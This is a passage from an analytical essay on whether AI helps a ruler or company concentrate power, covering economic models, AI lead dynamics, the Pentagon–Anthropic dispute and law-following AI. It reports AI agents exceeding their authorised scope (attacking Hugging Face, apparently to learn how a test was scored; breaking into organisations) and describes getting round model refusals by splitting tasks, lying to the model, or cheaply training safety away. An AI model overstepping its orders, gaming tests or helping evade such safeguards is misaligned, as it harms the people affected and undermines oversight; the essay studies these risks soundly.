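The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI could remove the main handicap of centralised systems. Twentieth-century dictatorships tried to gather more information in one place than anyone could process. Democracies did better because they spread information and decisions among many people. Machine learning improves with more data, so a government that ignored privacy and put a billion people's records in one database might train better systems than a country with many small databases.

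How much a larger database helps depends on what the government wants to learn. A million records are enough to estimate how common an ordinary illness is to within about a tenth of a percentage point, so a billion add little. But if a condition affects one person in a million, a million records contain about one case, while a billion contain about a thousand. Harari's argument is strongest for rare events, as long as the records were reported honestly.

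The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig offer a more exact version in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), which models a headquarters and its local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could still profit from that knowledge if she fell out with the chain. If she can't pass the knowledge on, the café is useless to headquarters without her, and the business does best when she owns it. But if AI can turn what she knows into data, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge.

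Whether it should then depends on two numbers. Let λ be how many times more an extra bit of effort produces when headquarters directs all the cafés together. Let α be the share of that effort's value that a manager could get on her own, without headquarters. With N cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only K, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

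With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination would have to make effort 12 times as productive if headquarters can keep track of ten cafés, 2.4 times if it can keep track of 50, and 1.2 times if it can keep track of all 100. AI favours the centre by raising K, the number of cafés headquarters can track, and by making local knowledge transferable.

Their best evidence comes from retail. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017.

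These changes happened mostly before modern AI and inside a market. Walmart's planners know what things cost because other people buy and sell them. They have one clear aim, profit, and they lose customers to competitors when they are wrong. A planning board for a whole country would have none of these advantages. Walmart's success therefore shows that central planning can work on a large scale, but not that it could replace the market around it.

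In a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb objects that knowledge can also flow from the centre to local decision-makers. Staff at a café chain's headquarters know a great deal about marketing and supply that local managers don't. If AI gave a restaurant owner the same skill at forecasting demand and managing stock, she might not need a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect the centre to keep the advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms can settle an argument about socialism.

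### Knowledge that people cannot or will not state

An experienced call-centre worker may calm angry customers without being able to explain how. Hayek assumed that society could use such knowledge only by leaving the decision to the person who had it, or at least with her cooperation. The working paper *Labor as Capital* describes how firms now record people's work in detail, train AI on the recordings, and then own a copy of the skill they used to rent by paying wages. For skills that show up in recordings, AI has weakened Hayek's argument considerably.

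AI helps less when people don't want to share what they know. A worker who expects recordings of her work to be used to replace her can avoid using her best techniques while she is being recorded, and a factory manager can understate how much his factory can produce to get an easier target. Shalizi knew of no good mathematical way to handle such lies, and fear of a ruler gives people more reason to tell them. Sensors can count the machines in a factory, but they can't measure how much more the workers could produce if they wanted to. Even in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a manager who owns nothing has less reason to learn anything worth recording.

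Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela defend Hayek in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023) by arguing that some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people trade. The toy maker in the tin example may not know whether zinc would do until tin becomes expensive and he has to try it, so no database could have contained the answer beforehand. Daron Acemoglu makes a similar point in Diplomatic Courier's *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023), where he reads Hayek as at least as interested in how information is created as in how people use it. *Context Engineering*, cpwalker's reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, also maintains that Hayek's problem survives AI.

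This is a good reply to a planner who relies on old records, but a planner could also run experiments, and an AI system could test zinc soldiers as well as the toy maker could. Stopping failed experiments is harder. The toy maker has to stop when the money runs out, but a state can keep funding a minister's favourite project for decades.

### Agreeing on aims

Before a computer can find the best plan, someone has to decide what "best" means. Kantorovich's method needs a weight for every product to work out how many bedsheets are worth giving up for another thousand nappies. Kantorovich avoided setting these weights by having the planners fix the proportions in advance, say three nappies for every towel, but someone still has to choose those proportions.

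Voting doesn't always settle it. Suppose three equally large districts rank three projects as follows:

- North: hospitals, housing, railways
- East: housing, railways, hospitals
- West: railways, hospitals, housing

Two of the three districts prefer hospitals to housing, two prefer housing to railways, and two prefer railways to hospitals, so even a perfect record of what everyone wants doesn't produce a winner.

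Markets don't need a vote, but Shalizi points out that they give more weight to the wishes of people with more money, so a rich person's whim can count for more than a poor family's need for food. AI that predicts what people would buy would copy that bias unless somebody decided how to correct it.

Shalizi thinks a dictator is no better placed, because one man can't have real preferences about millions of goods in thousands of places. He has to leave the details to officials, who fill them in with favouritism and guesswork. An AI system that knew the dictator well could guess more consistently than the officials do. The dictator may also not care how many towels are made, as long as his army and his palace get what they need. Disagreement about aims is therefore a much less serious problem for a ruler who doesn't want to serve the public than for planners who do.

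### A target that moves

The strongest objection to central control by AI is that everyone else's AI makes the economy harder to plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this in what they call a "red queen" scenario, where more machines create more situations that somebody has to foresee. A firm with AI can design more products, rewrite its contracts every hour and react to the planner's decisions while the planner is still making them.

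If the work of planning grows like n^3.5, as in Shalizi's formula, a computer 1,000 times faster can plan only about seven times as many goods in the same time. With the newer method, it can plan about 18 times as many. If the same improvement in computers let firms offer 20 times as many products, the planner would be worse off than before, despite the faster computer.

A ruler could forbid private AI and slow the economy down, much as Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution halting technological change to preserve its values. That would make the economy easier to plan but leave everyone poorer.

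A ruler could also avoid sending all the information to the centre. Hayek wrote that a planner must find some way to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". A machine could fill that role. A ruler with a million obedient AI managers could put one in every factory, let each use what it learned there, and have them trade with one another at prices. Unlike Lange's managers, they would have no reason to lie about their costs. They would make local decisions, such as how to use tin, while the ruler kept control over the economy's goals. Hayek's argument would then count against one giant calculation, but much less against one ruler. The machines would still have to find out what people wanted and could do, and people could hide this from them.

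### When a regime can afford waste

Efficiency may not determine whether concentrated power lasts, because a ruler can survive disastrous policies, as Mao did, and may not be trying to serve his people. Acemoglu observes that Stalin had enough information during the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, and that he used it to take as much grain as possible rather than miscalculating. Better computers might have helped him take more.

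A ruler can also leave most of the planning to others, as Deng Xiaoping did when he let markets use China's scattered knowledge. Hayek argued mostly against central planning, and an autocrat who accepts his argument can leave prices alone and concentrate on the army and the police.

A regime with no rivals may survive even terrible planning. Suppose AI makes an economy ten times as productive and central control wastes half of the added output. The regime would still have more than five times as much to spend as before.

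Competition from rivals can make waste a threat to a regime, but only slowly. If two countries start out equal and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 2%, the faster one is about twice as large after 70 years. The Soviet Union matched American nuclear forces for decades with a much smaller economy by spending a larger share of it on weapons. If a wasteful regime grew at the slower rate but began with an economy ten times the size of its rival's, it would keep its lead for more than two centuries. Waste would threaten it much sooner if it began with only a small lead, or if its rivals used AI to grow several times faster than it did.

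## Whether one group could get far enough ahead, with AI that obeys it

A wasteful regime can survive if it starts far enough ahead of its rivals. No company or government has that kind of lead in AI today. Anyone who expects AI to entrench a small group has to explain how the group would get that lead and why the AI would keep obeying the group.

### How a lead of months could grow

Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that people increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software developers already use it to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may come to need it to catch fraud, and police to stop killer drones. This protection works only while someone outside the leading company has AI good enough for the job. If one company got far ahead, Cotra writes, we might have to rely "entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

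Cotra describes two ways such a company could use its position. It could train its AI to obey the chief executive and then sell it to the army and the police, which would be like having foreign double agents run the whole government. Or it could sell its AI to nobody and have it develop weapons that threatened the US military.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Cotra argues that a lead of that size would matter much more once AI did most of the work of improving AI. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and one point stands for a month of progress at today's pace. If progress is steady, each developer gains six points every half-year. If progress accelerates, the points gained double every half-year, and the follower reaches each stage six months after the leader.

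| Time from now | Steady: leader | Steady: follower | Accelerating: leader | Accelerating: follower | Accelerating: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 months | 12 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 months | 18 | 12 | 42 | 18 | 24 |
| 18 months | 24 | 18 | 90 | 42 | 48 |
| 24 months | 30 | 24 | 186 | 90 | 96 |

If progress is steady, the gap stays at six points. If progress accelerates for two years, the follower is still six months behind, but that gap equals eight years of progress at today's pace.

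The gap keeps growing only if the acceleration continues. If the leader reached a limit at 42 points after a year, the follower would reach it six months later. The leader would have those six months to turn its advantage into something more lasting, such as weapons or control of a government. The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, followers hire the leader's staff, read its papers and train their own models on its models' answers.

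A group far ahead in AI research would also not necessarily be far ahead in everything else. A company's AI might design an excellent drone in an afternoon, but the company would still need a factory to build thousands of copies, and a government would probably notice the factory.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The best attempt to measure this feedback is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Better AI makes research more productive, but new ideas also get harder to find. The paper measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It estimates that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computers. Since companies began using AI agents to write code, each point has raised productivity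 by around 9%.

To illustrate the difference with a simplified example, suppose each point takes 15% more research than the last. If each point also makes research 9% more productive, each takes 1.15/1.09 = 1.055 times as long as the one before, and the eleventh takes 1.7 times as long as the first. If each point made research 20% more productive, the eleventh would take only about two-thirds as long as the first. In reality, progress has stayed fast partly because companies keep adding researchers and computers.

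The 9% figure is only mildly reassuring, because the return has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two researchers who worked on the paper call the calibration "very loose". They say they can't rule out either a long and rapid acceleration or one that fizzles out for lack of data, computing power or experiments.

Cunningham and his co-authors point out that even full automation of AI research would not guarantee acceleration, since ideas might get harder to find faster than AI improved. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple simulation in which growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The two results are compatible because Cunningham's concerns the feedback that exists now,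 while the simulation assumes that AI has already taken over the research.

The companies' own figures suggest that AI is doing more of this work, though not all of it. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. It later reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for those ratings. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

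Lines of code are also a poor measure of discovery. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Even Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI can't yet build its own successor without people, and that it isn't inevitable that it ever will.

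So far the companies have had trouble staying ahead. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had models from OpenAI and Anthropic tied for first on 7 September 2026, and by the end of the month a newer Anthropic model led alone. Open models have also followed fairly closely. Epoch AI, which maintains the capabilities index, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) that they were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, it estimated that the gap was about three months on average.

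These comparisons leave out models that a company keeps to itself, so outsiders can't judge a company's lead from the products they can buy. In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, was too dangerous to release publicly. It gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems first. This was probably sensible, but it meant a private company decided who could use the model to defend themselves first.

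Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally. That would prevent a secret lead, but Anthropic would then have had to sell Mythos to anyone who wanted it or stop using it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose giving access only to courts, legislators and auditors, which would avoid most of this problem. Cotra also considers keeping several companies level, but she thinks this would be hard to arrange and that a closer race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe.

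Another remedy is to slow the feedback itself. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law that Dario Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026. A company could not use a much more capable model to develop the next one for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. A 90-day wait would allow at most four generations of such models a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic already waits 14 days, which would allow 26 generations a year.

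If every developer had to wait, a six-month lead could not so easily grow into an eight-year one. A company that waits alone loses ground. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead if its rivals kept going. Amodei therefore wants the rules to be compulsory, but an American law would not bind a Chinese developer. Some people think he doesn't go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

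### When a government wants control of the model

A company with the best AI would still have offices, data centres and employees within reach of the police. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader named Linch argued that a government would probably nationalise leading AI companies, at least in part, before they could overpower it. The president's staff might then decide what the AI was trained to do. American presidents have taken over other industries. Wilson took over the railways in 1917. Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, but returned them after the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to take them.

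The US Department of Defense has punished Anthropic for limiting what the armed forces can do with Claude, though it has not tried to take over the company. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

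After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and formally did so four days later, on 3 March 2026. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations took the order of events as a sign that he had decided first and found reasons afterwards.

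Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on the designation under each. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one law as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department needed only a reasonable security concern under the second law and did not have to show that Anthropic was hostile.

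The appeals court's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court held two other facts against Anthropic: it had trained the model, and it could in theory push updates to it. Any developer that trains its own models could face that objection.

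Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the exclusion stands for now. On 18 November the Trump administration urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

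The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is evidence against the idea that a company could soon overpower the US government. Hegseth cut Anthropic out of military work with a signature, and the company could only sue. Anthropic kept growing anyway. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

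A government can also get around one company's refusal by buying from another. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude. Anthropic's limits would therefore protect people only if its competitors kept similar ones, and the ruling gives them a reason not to.

The department also has a reasonable argument. A commander can't rely on a supplier that might object halfway through an operation, and Americans elected the president but not Anthropic's board. If Anthropic could veto any military operation it disliked, it would have some of the unaccountable power that Cotra fears. But a president who could make every supplier remove its limits on how its AI is used would face one fewer obstacle to using AI against his own citizens.

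### When AI exceeds its orders

Reliable obedience makes AI a better tool for a tyrant. Without it, AI may escape everyone's control, including the tyrant's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats a tyrant's use of AI and the loss of control over AI as separate dangers.

Several incidents in 2026 showed that today's systems don't reliably stay within their orders. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal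 safety tests, WSJ reports*.

These agents exceeded their authority, but they might still obey a tyrant. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, and an agent that breaks rules for that reason may still attack civilians when ordered to.

The incidents do suggest that a ruler would take a serious risk if he replaced his army with such systems soon. If he had 10,000 agents, each doing 100 tasks a day, and they exceeded their orders only once in every 10,000 tasks, he would have 100 incidents a day, and some might involve weapons.

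This protection is unlikely to last if the problem has a technical solution. OpenAI can't sell a model that it has shelved, so it has a strong commercial reason to make the next one stay within its orders. A ruler could later buy or seize that model. He might also accept the risk before then if he thought a rival was about to get ahead.

### AI that refuses

A developer could instead try to build AI that accepts correction but refuses to help anyone seize power. The best-known attempt is Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have historically needed. To judge whether someone's bid for power is legitimate, it asks Claude to consider whether they won it through a fair process, such as an election, or through fraud and force, whether courts, voters and the press can still hold them to account, and whether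 they act openly or depend on secrecy.

A plotter could avoid these questions by dividing the work. One copy of Claude might draw up a list of officials, another might arrange transport for troops, and a third might draft an emergency decree. Each copy would see only its own task, which could be innocent by itself. A plotter could also lie to the model. Xu Qinxian could see for himself that the crowds in Beijing included ordinary people, but a model has only the information it gets from its cameras and users, and someone could falsely tell it that the people in the square were armed.

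Refusal is also only a safeguard if retraining doesn't remove it. Under the constitution, Claude may refuse as a conscientious objector, but it should not deceive or sabotage its overseers, or resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic's reason is that training might have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing, so people need to be able to correct it. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or is training it without authority, it should stop helping, but it still should not use deception or sabotage, or resist retraining or shutdown.

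A chief executive, a government that had taken over the company, or a thief who had stolen the model could retrain Claude to drop its objections. Almost anyone could do the same to an open model. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

At a company, retraining a leading model in secret would be harder because other employees might notice. Suppose it took five engineers, and each independently had a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

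1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

If AI did most of the work and only one engineer had to know, the chance would drop to 30%. The automation that could widen a company's lead would also remove many of the people who might stop its leaders from misusing it. Cotra therefore wants internal controls that would stop a chief executive from secretly changing how the AI is trained, and an outside party to verify those controls.

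### Who decides what is legitimate

Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution itself, without voters' approval. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose a more public standard, the law. They warn against "AI henchmen", systems that obey their owners even when this means breaking the law. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse illegal orders, and think governments should be especially careful to use only such agents in positions of power. An agent could have legal duties without having any rights. Cotra similarly asks companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company.

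Law is a good candidate for the standard because voters can change it through their representatives, and a chief executive can't rewrite it alone. It also fits part of what the Department of Defense asked for, since a law-following model could serve all lawful purposes and still refuse to help a president defy the Supreme Court. But this standard would allow some things Anthropic wanted to prevent. For example, American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model that objected only to illegal surveillance might help analyse them.

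It can also be hard to know what the law is. An AI system ordered in April 2026 to remove Claude from a contractor's computers would have had to guess how two courts would rule months later. A designer could let such a system carry out orders of doubtful legality that a court could later reverse, and make it wait for a judge before doing anything no court could undo, such as firing on a crowd. That would work for a software contract, but in a real emergency a ruler would say there was no time to wait.

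Law-following AI would protect people least where the ruler makes the law. In China it would enforce the Communist Party's rules more consistently than many officials do. A democracy can also give its ruler the power to make law, legally or nearly so. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament's approval. Because the Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding and stormtroopers surrounded the building during the vote, a law-following AI would have had to decide whether the act was a valid law.
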